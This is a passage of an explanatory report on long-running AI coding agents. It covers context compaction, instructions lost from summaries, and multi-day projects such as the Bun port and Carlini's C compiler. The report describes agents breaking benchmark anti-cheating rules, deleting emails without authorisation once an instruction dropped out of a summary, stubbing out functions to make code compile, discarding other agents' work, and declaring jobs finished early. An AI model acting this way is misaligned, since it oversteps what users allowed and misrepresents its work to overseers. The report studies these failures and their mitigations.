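All 15 agent runs, three per model, made a profit, so none collapsed as the 2025 runs had. But only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program, and it did so in all three of its runs. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that changing stocks and seasons may explain part of this.

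The program did well with very little memory, and several of the agents' mistakes did not come from a lack of it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left machines empty on a quarter of machine-days, even while it had suitable products in the warehouse. Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times. One of these orders included 80 units of a product that had not sold for weeks, when the agent already had 2,158 in stock and could have checked that number with one query.

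Memory might have kept GLM-5.3-Flash from repeating a mistake. On day 163, it tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when only three units remained. It got an error and corrected the plan successfully, but submitted the original plan again five days later.

Andon Labs has since moved from simulation to real businesses. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. Early entries include Santa Picked Up, which made four sales and lost $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs, which made two sales and lost $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so it is too early to judge from these figures how well the agents can run them.

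### What a larger window would change

The port needs about 800,000 tokens for the old program and 6 million for the agent's 3,000 turns. A window of 10 million tokens would hold both. A single agent could then see the discount and invoice modules together, check its new code against the original and reread Monday's decisions on Wednesday. It would not need compaction, which could lose a rule, or a brief, which could omit the rounding.

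By the last turn, the agent would have processed 11.4 billion tokens, most of them many times over, which would be expensive. If 120 workers instead took 25 turns each and started with briefs of 30,000 tokens, they would process about 168 million in total, less than a sixtieth as many. The orchestrator and reviewers would add to that, but dividing the work would still be much cheaper. It would also keep each input short, which matters if length alone makes the model less accurate.

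The larger window is therefore most useful for code whose parts depend on each other. The company might pay for one agent to read all the code that handles money, while workers with short briefs translate the independent modules. Somebody would still have to decide which modules belong together, but a wrong guess would matter less if the window had room to spare.

A larger window can't supply information that nobody has written down, such as the fact that another program also reads the database. It doesn't make an agent check the stock before ordering or wait for a late delivery. It also keeps mistakes in the agent's input as well as facts. The misleading note about whole cents would stay there until Wednesday evening, along with every module written to comply with it.

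## What survives when an agent summarises its past or keeps notes?

The port's 3,000 turns add about 6 million tokens, so an agent with a million-token window has to remove most of its history before Wednesday evening. If the scaffold shortens the history whenever it reaches 160,000 tokens, it will do so about 37 times. What the agent still knows on Wednesday depends on how the scaffold shortens the history and on what the agent has stored elsewhere.

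### What each method loses

The simplest method deletes old tool outputs. The agent keeps its own reasoning and a record of each action, but a short placeholder replaces the contents of the files it read and the results of the tests it ran. This takes no extra model call and leaves the task and its rules in place. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Lindenbauer and colleagues in which agents using this method fixed as many software bugs as agents that wrote summaries, at lower cost. An agent can easily reopen a file if it needs the contents again, but it can't repeat a test on code it has since rewritten. The agent's own text also keeps growing, so a long run will need another method too.

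Most coding agents therefore write summaries. When the history reaches a threshold, the scaffold prompts the model to describe the goal, the work done so far and the next steps. The agent then continues in a fresh context that contains the summary. Anything the summary omits is lost from the window, which can include the reasons for decisions and the approaches that failed. A summary can also distort what it keeps. For example, "the discount module may round too early" could become "checked the rounding in the discount module".

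Files and progress logs survive any number of compactions, and other agents can read them. But they contain only what an agent chose to record at the time, and they help only an agent that opens them.

Searchable memory is meant to keep everything. *MemGPT*, a 2023 system by Packer and colleagues, borrows from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large disk. It treats the context window as the memory and outside databases as the disk. The model calls functions to save text, search past messages and load the results. When the window is nearly full, the program warns the model so that it can save what it needs. The old messages stay in the database, but the agent finds only what it searches for, and the worker on the discount module has no reason to search for how the invoice module rounds.

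Subagents save space in the orchestrator's context window, but if a subagent reports only that its module passed the tests, a discovery such as the late rounding doesn't reach the other agents.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a way to keep the input outside the context window. A program stores the whole text as a variable, and the model writes code that can search the text, split it and send each piece to a new model call with a question. To find the rounding mistake, the model could write a loop that asks whether each of the 120 modules rounds fractions of a cent or passes them on, and then compare the 120 short answers. Nobody has to guess in advance which lines will matter. However, the model sees only what its code returns, so if it words the question badly, it would get 120 useless answers.

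This method should help most when an answer depends on the whole input. Salle and colleagues cite results from the same paper for a GPT-5 agent that summarised its context. It scored 70.5 on a web research test, but only 0.1 on a test in which almost every line affects the answer. The recursive method did better. In those tests the agent received the long input at the start, whereas an agent in a three-day job produces most of the text itself.

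### Does the method change the result?

Salle and colleagues built five methods into OpenCode, an open-source scaffold for coding agents, to compare them on long jobs. In the first, the model doing the task wrote a plain summary. The other four each changed one thing: one deleted old tool outputs during the task, one saved the full history to a file, one removed older reasoning before the summary, and one had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summary.

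The agents worked on three benchmarks. In PaperBench, they wrote the code needed to reproduce a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, they rebuilt a program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. In PostTrainBench, they had ten hours to train a small language model to do better on a particular test. The study covered three papers, two programs and six combinations of model and test, with two runs of each task per setting.

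The researchers first varied the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.4 compacted its context an average of 15 times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex 28 times. At the highest, both averaged about two times or fewer. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both have windows of about a million tokens, and their scores barely changed, although the PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro also has a million-token window, but it compacted too rarely for its results to be informative. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored about 0.60 on PaperBench with thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more, but 0.38 at 160,000.

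They then compared the five methods at the 160,000-token threshold. None clearly beat the plain summary on any benchmark, and some did worse on PaperBench:

| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 0.59 | 0.38 | Baseline |
| Old tool outputs deleted | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Full history saved to a file | No clear change | About 0.24 | No clear change |
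| Older reasoning removed | 0.43 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Summary by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.18 | No clear change |

Saving the full history brought no improvement, even though it let the agent look up anything that compaction had left out of the summary. Perhaps an agent is unlikely to search for details when nothing in its context shows that they are missing. The last two rows show that a method can help one model and harm another. Each PaperBench figure rests on only about six runs, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

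### Progress on disk and progress in the window

Salle and colleagues suspect that the scores held up because the goal in these benchmarks never changes and the agent's work is in files. After a compaction, the agent can read the files and carry on.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much depends on where an agent's progress is stored. They collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. A quarter, half or three quarters of the way through a successful run, they replaced the history with a summary about a tenth as long, written by one of 12 models. The agent then continued from the saved state of its files, with the original task instructions and as many actions as the successful run had left.

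On average, the agent completed 56.7% of the tasks. With summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12, it completed 68.5%. These figures probably overstate the harm from compaction. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time has about an even chance of solving it three times in a row, so the agent might have failed some of the tasks even without compaction. The limit on actions also left it little room to repeat a step. Some summaries were extremely short. In the coding tasks, the history averaged 2,300 tokens a quarter of the way through, which left about 230 for the summary.

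The timing of the compaction is more informative than the average:

| Point of compaction | Web search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, saved files but no summary | Coding, original files and no summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

Three quarters of the way through a coding task, much of the progress was in the files. An agent continuing from that point with no record of the earlier work still finished 71.9% of the tasks, and giving it a summary raised that by 14 percentage points. In web search, the evidence was only in the history, so a later summary had to cover more evidence and could omit more of it.

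Agents were more likely to repeat work when a summary omitted something important. Summaries presented a guess as fact in 57% of the failed runs that ended early and 46% of those that used up all their actions.

The port's code is on disk, so an orchestrator that loses its history can still see which modules exist. But it can lose what it has learned about how they depend on each other, just as an agent can lose the evidence from a web search. If the orchestrator has worked out that three modules expect fractions of a cent, that finding may survive only if the next summary includes it or an agent writes it in the progress notes.

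### Which instructions go missing

An agent can lose its instructions while its benchmark score stays the same. ProgramBench has three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program into its submission, must not use the internet, and must produce a new program that is its own work. These rules appear only in the first message, so after a compaction the agent sees them only if the summary includes them.

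The instructions for writing the summary included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, but the first summary still left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules. That average rose to 1.93 by the tenth compaction, 2.41 by the fifteenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth. Claude Sonnet 5 judged which rules each summary contained. One of the researchers independently labelled 110 of the summaries and mostly agreed with it.

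This loss is slower than the first compaction would suggest. If each rule had a 31% chance (0.92 / 3) of disappearing at every compaction, independently of the others, the number missing after ten would be

3 × (1 − 0.693¹⁰) = 2.9

To get from 0.92 missing rules to 1.93, the next nine compactions need to drop only about 7% of the remaining rules each time.

Differences between the models could explain much of this:

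| Model | Rules missing from an average summary | Summaries with all three missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

The average number of rules lost per compaction can fall even if the remaining rules in each run are as likely to be lost as before. As an invented example, suppose that half of the runs lose 58% of their remaining rules at every compaction and the other half lose 3%. On average, about 0.9 rules would be missing after the first compaction and 1.9 after the tenth, close to the observed figures. The first half would lose nearly all its rules within a few compactions, so most of the surviving rules would then be in runs that seldom lose any.

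A rule that reaches the first summary may also be more likely to be copied into the next one, because it is now in a short list of instructions instead of 160,000 tokens of history. A rule left out of a summary could return if the agent had written it in a file and read it again.

On the other hand, rules may disappear within a single run even more slowly than the averages suggest. At the lowest threshold, Opus 4.6 compacted only about five times per run, so the averages for later compactions come mostly from the GPT models, which drop more rules. Part of the rise from 0.92 to 2.65 may therefore reflect which runs were still going.

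The gap between the models may not be due to ability alone, because Salle and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning effort and the two GPT models at medium effort.

The researchers also looked at other kinds of instruction that people give coding agents. In 44 real sessions from the SWE-chat collection, they found 269 instructions that still applied when the scaffold compacted the context. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6% of the feature requirements, which specify what to build, but 36% of the process instructions, which concern how to work, and 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone. When a second model checked the results, it counted 24.5% of all instructions as missing instead of 19%, with a similar contrast between types. Unlike many feature requirements, an instruction to ask before changing the database leaves no trace in the code.

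Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, report much heavier losses. They inserted instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" into histories of about 100,000 tokens. The summaries and other shortened versions kept only 17% of these instructions on average. Most of the models that wrote the summaries were small, and the instruction usually appeared only once, at the start. Some histories joined more than a hundred separate conversations, so a model might have assumed that an instruction from the first was out of date. However, the instruction began with a statement that it applied for the rest of the session.

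The same experiments suggest several ways to reduce the loss. In one set of histories, about 90% of instructions survived when the history was only 10,000 tokens long. Instructions near the end generally survived better, and calling an instruction important or repeating it also helped. Even with these measures, instructions in long histories could still be lost. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 instructions that developers had written in real bug reports and feature requests, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

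### Do agents break the rules that summaries drop?

A missing rule does harm only if the agent would have acted differently with it. In Salle and colleagues' appendix on ProgramBench, Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 cheating runs, GPT-5.4 in 1 of 11, and GPT-5.3-Codex in none of 10. Salle and colleagues write in the main text that cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules could not have started it, but the timings support this only for Claude Opus 4.6.

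In 15 of those 21 runs by the GPT models, the latest summary no longer contained the rule the agent then broke. This is weak evidence that the omission caused the cheating, because most of these models' summaries lacked most of the rules. The researchers therefore looked at runs with no violation before the first compaction. Agents broke a missing rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%), and a rule the summary had kept in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). With so few violations, the difference could easily be chance.

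They also recalculated the scores on ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The ordinary scores stayed level as the number of compactions rose. The adjusted scores fell from 0.03 below the task average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more. But runs with many compactions are also long, which gives the agent more time to break a rule.

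An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows a clearer link between losing an instruction in a summary and breaking it. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had to suggest which emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before compaction, when its history was replaced with a summary. Afterwards, it received a message to continue that did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the instruction survived (8%).

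In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) changed only the summary. The model GLM-5.1 broke a company's rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, but never when the same summary included it. Chen also had models continue from one another's summaries. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of cases after its own summaries but in 53% after summaries by a DeepSeek model. Whether an agent follows rules may therefore depend on which model wrote its summary.

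Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to a company, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. A model has probably learned the general norms in training, but it can know a company's spending limit only from its input. The port's database rule is a company-specific rule.

The danger would be less immediate in most work than these tests suggest. In the tests, the forbidden action was the obvious next step, while an agent rebuilding a program may go hours without any reason to use the internet. Chen also kept the summaries very short. In one comparison, lengthening them from 15 to 300 words cut violations from 28% to 7%.

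### Restating the rules after each compaction

If a model doesn't reliably include the rules in its summary, an ordinary program can copy them into the new context word for word. Two of these studies tested this approach. In Chen's experiments with seven models, compaction raised the violation rate from zero to 30%, and copying the rules back after each compaction returned it to zero. The rules took up about 47 tokens.

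Restating the rule was less effective in the inbox experiment. When the user's first message after compaction repeated the instruction not to act, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13. In at least one session, the summary had already redefined the job as deleting unwanted emails, which conflicted with the repeated instruction.

Wang and colleagues also tried keeping the rules separate from the start. A small model read each user message and added any lasting instructions to a list, which the scaffold attached to every summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the instructions. With the list attached, a model choosing between a permitted and a forbidden action chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% with the summary alone and 50% by guessing. Prompting the summarising model to preserve constraints worked less well. On chat histories,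 it kept fewer than 40% of the instructions, compared with 90% for the list.

Another way to protect a rule is to put it in text that isn't compacted. In one of Chen's tests, compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in the system prompt, which the scaffold left intact. When the user gave the same rule during the conversation, compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points.

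The port's database rule should therefore survive, because the scaffold puts the rule file into every call. Decisions made during the work are more likely to be lost. If the agents discover on Tuesday that they must keep fractions of a cent until they calculate the invoice total, a program that reads only the user's messages would miss this, so an agent has to add it to a file that the scaffold also restates. Someone or something must also remove outdated decisions, or the scaffold will restate those too.

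Restated rules can still fail, and most of these tests covered a single compaction, whereas the port might need dozens. In a larger version of Chen's experiment, the true violation rate with restated rules could have been as high as 1.4%. At a rate of 1%, the agents would break a rule about 12 times over the port's 1,200 opportunities. Besides restoring rules lost in compaction, restating helps because agents also overlook rules that are far back in a long history. GPT-5.5 did so in 12.4% of the tests in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

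### Choosing when to compact

Summarising at a fixed threshold can interrupt an agent halfway through a calculation. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the model choose when to summarise. Their scaffold, SelfCompact, regularly asks the model whether to summarise. Under a short list of criteria, the model should summarise when it has finished a subtask, but wait if it is stuck or in the middle of a derivation. It has to support its decision with quotations from its own history.

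| Method | GLM-4.7-Flash, web research | Qwen3-4B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| No compaction | 36.6% | 38.9% |
| Compaction on a fixed schedule | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| Model decides, without criteria | 41.0% | 40.9% |
| Model decides, with criteria | 46.4% | 45.5% |

Without the written criteria, letting the model decide when to summarise was no better than summarising on a fixed schedule. Some models used the summary tool at unhelpful moments, and others hardly used it at all.

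Every form of compaction in the table beat keeping the full history. A summary can remove abandoned ideas and irrelevant search results that distract the model, and give it room to continue. But it can also make a good answer worse. After a scheduled summary, the small Qwen model went from a wrong answer to a right one in 1,486 cases and from right to wrong in 1,009.

In the web research tests, SelfCompact cost between a third and two thirds less per question than no compaction, because the model had less text to reread. For two of the three models, it cost more than summarising on a fixed schedule, partly because of the extra prompts asking when to summarise. All the models were open-weight and worked on separate questions, and the tests did not measure whether instructions survived. In the port, a good moment to summarise would be just after a module passes its tests, when the agent has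 the least unfinished reasoning in its window.

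## What have agents accomplished in runs lasting days?

Teams of agents have written large programs in runs of one to two weeks, several times as long as the port would take. Most accounts come from people who built the agents or work for companies that sell them. The runs differ a good deal in how much a person helped and whether the agents had reliable tests.

### Long jobs in short sessions

Anthropic's post *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) covers jobs that don't fit in one context window. According to a Chinese summary, Seven Mental's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, the post's methods were meant to prevent two failures. Some agents attempted the whole program in one session, ran out of context and left half-finished code that the next session couldn't understand. Others saw that a lot of code already existed and declared the job complete.

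In Anthropic's scaffold, the first agent therefore wrote a list of more than 200 features, a progress log and a script for starting the program. In each later session, an agent read the log, built one feature, tested it in a web browser as a user would, and saved the code with an updated log.

In a later post, Anthropic describes a further problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work early when it estimated that it was near its context limit. Compaction alone didn't fix this, so the scaffold had to clear the window completely and start a new agent from a handover file. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have this problem, and Anthropic then removed the resets from its scaffold.

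The longest runs also kept the code on disk and gave each agent a limited task. "Agents worked for two weeks" usually means many short sessions run one after another.

### Three large programs

In January 2026, Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor's planner and worker agents had spent close to a week building a web browser called FastRender. The agents wrote over a million lines of code in about 1,000 files.

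*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Carlini in February, describes a two-week experiment at Anthropic in which sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, which turns source code in the language C into a program that a computer can run. The agents had no orchestrator. Each one claimed a task by creating a file named after the task, did the work, merged the other agents' changes and deleted the file. An agent that found a task taken could pick another, whereas locks had badly slowed Cursor's first team because its agents had to wait for a single shared file. When a session ended, the scaffold started a new one with an empty context.

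The agents needed nearly 2,000 sessions. Even if all sixteen worked around the clock, the average session lasted less than three hours.

The third project closely resembles the port in this report's example. Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the language Zig and wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines in 11 days in May. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was testing his employer's unreleased model, an early version of Claude Fable 5.

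Sumner first spent about three hours working out with the model how to translate each Zig pattern into Rust, and the model wrote the results in a guide. Other agents studied how long the program needed to keep each piece of data in memory and recorded their proposals in a second file. After a trial on three files, the scaffold started on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for errors, and a fourth applied the corrections.

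None of the new code worked at first. After the code was reorganised, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the scaffold divided among 64 agents. Once the program compiled, agents fixed the commands that crashed, and then the tests that failed. Sumner ran about 50 workflows of this kind.

| | Cursor's browser | Carlini's compiler | Sumner's port of Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Close to a week | Two weeks | 11 days |
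| Agents at once | About 2,000 at the peak | 16 | About 64 at the peak |
| Cost in model fees | No published figure | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |
| Size of the result | Over 1 million lines | 100,000 lines | About 1 million added lines |
| Help during the run | None | New tests and checks | Constant monitoring by one engineer |
| Main verifiers | Compiler, reference screenshots | Test suites, an existing compiler | The old program's test suite |
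| Known faults | Failed builds, no working JavaScript | Slow output, some missing parts | 19 regressions, since fixed |

The port of Bun cost about 31 cents per line of the original program. At that rate, porting the 80,000-line billing program would cost about $25,000, plus the engineer's time. Lin writes that Cursor's agents used trillions of tokens. At the average price Sumner paid, about $2.10 per million tokens, each trillion would cost about $2.1 million. Cursor used other models, so this is only a rough estimate.

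### How much did people help?

Cursor's run is the clearest case of agents working without help. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin said that nobody could steer a run once it had started, only stop it. The longest run lasted about a week. People did a lot of work beforehand, since Lin found that coordination and focus depended heavily on the wording of the prompts and took much experimentation.

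The agents wrote the compiler by themselves, while Carlini watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks that stopped such changes from entering the shared code. The agents still needed a person to notice when they were no longer making progress and to change their setup.

Sumner intervened most, reading the agents' output for most of the 11 days and having the workflows changed when something went wrong. About two minutes into the translation of all the files, some agents ran commands that set aside or discarded other agents' unfinished work, so Sumner had the workflow changed to forbid those commands. Later, agents told to make the code compile replaced difficult functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner instructed the reviewers to reject any workaround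 that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

Some of Bun's tests start thousands of processes or fill the disk. Sumner reports that written rules were not enough to contain them, so he used the operating system to limit memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

Under the definition of "reliable for days" at the start of this report, Sumner's changes to the workflows count as rescues. He changed the instructions that produced faulty code and let the agents redo the work, so he rarely had to correct individual lines. This allowed one engineer to supervise a million lines of new code. But the run doesn't show what would have happened if he had left the agents alone for all 11 days. They might have filled the program with empty functions.

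### How much did the agents owe to existing tests?

Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same tests worked on both the old program and the new one. On one version of Linux, the suite contained 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks. Willison (2026) calls this suite crucial to the port.

The suite also divided the remaining work, since each failing test file gave an agent a separate problem with a clear sign of success. In the first full run, 972 files failed, and two days later 23 still did. The agents also had the old code, which settled nearly every design question. Sumner chose a line-by-line translation partly for this reason and postponed structural improvements.

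Carlini's agents had no internet access and no old program to translate, but they had a well-defined language and existing test suites for compilers. Carlini writes that the verifier has to be nearly perfect, because agents will otherwise solve the wrong problem. To save space in the context window, he had the tests print only a few lines and save the details in a file. Agents could also run a small sample of the tests instead of waiting hours for the full suite.

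This worked until the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. A kernel that doesn't start gives agents only one failure to work on, instead of the hundreds of separate failures in a test suite. All 16 agents therefore found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini's solution used GCC, an established compiler that could handle the whole kernel. His program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it failed, the program moved some of those files back to GCC and tried again, until it had narrowed the fault to a few files. Different agents could then fix faults in different files.

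Even this missed some faults, because certain pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so Carlini also had to search for such pairs. The rounding mistake in the billing program is the same kind of fault, and the old program could be used as GCC was. A test program could run the old discount module with the new invoice module, then the new discount module with the old invoice module, and then both new modules together.

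The browser had weaker checks. Lin's team put copies of the official web standards in the project for agents to consult, and the agents compared screenshots of their pages with reference images. The Rust compiler also caught some errors. But an agent can misread a standard, and a matching screenshot is little evidence that the parts of a browser not needed to produce a static picture work correctly.

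Of the three projects, those with stronger checks produced more usable programs. This is consistent with verification being decisive, but three cases can't establish it. Sumner, whose project had the best tests, also had the newest model and gave the agents the most attention. Translating a program, as Sumner's agents did, may also be easier than writing one.

### What was wrong with the results?

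The new version of Bun passed the entire test suite on six platforms before Sumner merged it, and he checked that the agents had not skipped or deleted any tests. Users and developers have since found 19 regressions (things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one), and Bun's team has fixed them all.

Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. In one case, the old Zig program put a necessary step inside an assertion, a check that programmers add to catch mistakes. Zig ran the step in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent removes the assertion and the step with it from the version that users receive. The program therefore worked for developers and failed for some users. A reviewer comparing the two lines side by side could easily approve the translation, as could a reviewer of the new discount module.

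Another regression came from a temporary value that an agent had left in the code. The value reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the new limit.

The old version had faults too. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs found in the last Zig release, though some of the fixes came from later work. Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, has used the Rust version since June. Willison found supporting evidence in his installed copy, which contained a Bun version number that did not yet exist as a regular release.

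Carlini's compiler can build Linux for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It can't generate compact enough code for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, so it uses GCC for that part. Its assembler and linker, which do the last steps of building a program, still had bugs. The programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but didn't fully succeed, because repairs kept breaking other features.

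Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes a review by Chris Lattner, the creator of the widely used compiler system LLVM. Lattner was generally impressed and called the compiler a "competent textbook implementation" rather than an experimental research compiler.

The browser attracted the most criticism. Two days after Cursor announced it, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the published code failed to compile, with 34 errors. None of the roughly 100 earlier saved versions that embedding-shapes checked compiled cleanly. Cursor had published a video and written of "meaningful progress" without providing a version that others could run, though it had never claimed that the browser was ready for use.

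Lin told Willison that the agents could leave small errors in the code on purpose, because requiring every change to compile would have made hundreds of agents wait for one another. He said that most errors disappeared after a few more changes and that the number of errors stayed stable. But a program with a stable number of errors may still almost never work. If the code had five open errors on average, and they came and went independently, it would be free of errors only *e*⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, of the time. To get a usable version, somebody has to stop new work and let the agents finish their repairs.

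Lin soon published a version that did build. In a demonstration for Willison about a week after the criticism, it displayed pages from Wikipedia, GitHub and CNN, somewhat slowly. JavaScript did not work because an agent had switched it off while others were still building support for it. The agents had also used existing code for some page layouts, although the browser was supposed to be written from scratch. Lin acknowledged that he had not specified in his instructions how much outside code they could use.

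The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* quotes Oliver Medhurst, a former engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox. He found it impressive that the program somewhat worked but called it "incredibly bloated". He said two other new browsers, Ladybird and Servo, do much more with about a million lines of code each.

*One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that the critic, embedding-shapes, then spent three days directing a single agent, which wrote a working browser in 20,000 lines of code. The browser used the operating system to draw text and images but no other outside code. The comparison shows that a million lines of code are poor evidence of what agents have accomplished. It doesn't measure the value of a team, because the single agent had a person to guide it and the two browsers may differ in what they can do.

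These are all single projects that somebody thought worth describing. If a scaffold succeeded in only one attempt out of ten, a report of that attempt could still be impressive. Nobody has published the results of running one of these projects ten times with the same model and instructions. Carlini had given the compiler task to earlier models, and Opus 4.5 could write a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program.

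### Work without ready-made tests

Anthropic's second scaffold was meant for the many jobs that begin with a short request instead of a complete program and its tests. It had a planner, a generator that wrote the code, and an evaluator that used the finished application as a person would.

In one test, the request was a single sentence asking for a program to make retro video games. The planner turned it into 16 features, to be built in ten stages. Before each stage, the generator and the evaluator agreed on the criteria for finishing it. The third stage alone had 27.

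According to *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, a single agent spent 20 minutes and $9 on the request, while the larger scaffold spent 6 hours and $200. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The larger scaffold's program produced a playable game, although one level had a wall the player could not get past. The single agent might have done better with a larger budget, so this one comparison can't separate the effect of the roles from that of the budget.

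The evaluator needed a lot of help to become useful. At first, it found real faults but then judged them unimportant and approved the work. Over several rounds, an engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with and changed its prompt. The evaluator's standard therefore had to come from someone who knew what a good result looked like.

With Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the ten stages and kept the planner and the evaluator. Building a music production program then took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button did nothing, but it couldn't judge the music because the model can't process audio.

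Zheng, Fang and colleagues also studied planning and checking on everyday requests, such as researching a subject and preparing a report. Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, describe a scaffold that divides a request into at most six parts, passes short results from one part to the next, and checks the final product against the original request. They ran it on 104 tasks with the model GLM-5.2 and then removed the planning, the checking or both:

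| Version | Average score (0 to 1) | Average time | Tasks with a perfect score | Tasks with a score of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 28 minutes | 52 | 9 |
| Division into parts only | 0.804 | 38 minutes | 54 | 3 |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 30 minutes | 51 | 2 |
| Both | 0.821 | 54 minutes | 58 | 5 |

Both additions seem to help a little. The final check alone produced about two thirds of the gain and added two minutes per task, while using both nearly doubled the time. A language model gave the full version a perfect score on only 56% of tasks.

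The scaffold stopped every task after two hours, so the evaluation does not show that the agents can work for a day. It also only weakly supports the claim that the design works well with any model. Scores across the five models ranged from 0.613 to 0.821, and only GLM-5.2 was tested without planning and checking. Even without them, GLM-5.2 scored higher than OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, at 0.664. Much of the lead over Codex may therefore come from the model or from the rest of the scaffold.

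Open-ended research is a harder test because nobody knows the answer beforehand. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't find them online. The papers' authors, who knew the subject well, then judged the results.

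The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. Six days is about as long as Cursor's browser run, so lack of time is not an obvious explanation. In a software project, a failed test shows an agent within minutes that an idea doesn't work, but a research agent may run an experiment perfectly and still not know whether it was the right one. The study is only early evidence because it covers just two papers, and authors may prefer an approach close to their own.

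Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), reports that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent research tasks of 4 to 8 hours still needed human intervention. If, hypothetically, 80% of such tasks succeeded, fewer than 40% would succeed without help, and a company that wants to leave agents alone overnight needs to know that lower rate.

### Days, tokens and human hours

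How many days a run lasts depends partly on the number of agents and the speed of the machines. Adding agents can shorten a run if the work divides well. Sumner had forgotten to raise a limit on disk speed, and a single slow search could stop all reading and writing for minutes, which made the run longer without making the job harder.

A token count measures how much text the models processed, including rereading and failed attempts. The port of Bun used 78.6 billion tokens, but 92% of them were text that the system had already processed and stored for reuse, which leaves 6.6 billion. The C compiler took 2.1 billion by Carlini's count, which doesn't list stored text separately, so the Bun and compiler totals may not be comparable. In Lin's demonstration, one group of agents working on how the browser handles page styles had used 13.4 billion tokens in 46 hours, about six times the total for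 the whole compiler.

Human working time is a better guide to the size of a job, though people have to estimate it. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year for the port, or roughly 6,000 working hours. That is about four hours for each of the 1,448 files. The agents had many tasks that would each take an engineer a few hours, rather than one unbroken task of 6,000 hours, and they had a compiler and a test suite to find where the parts did not fit together.

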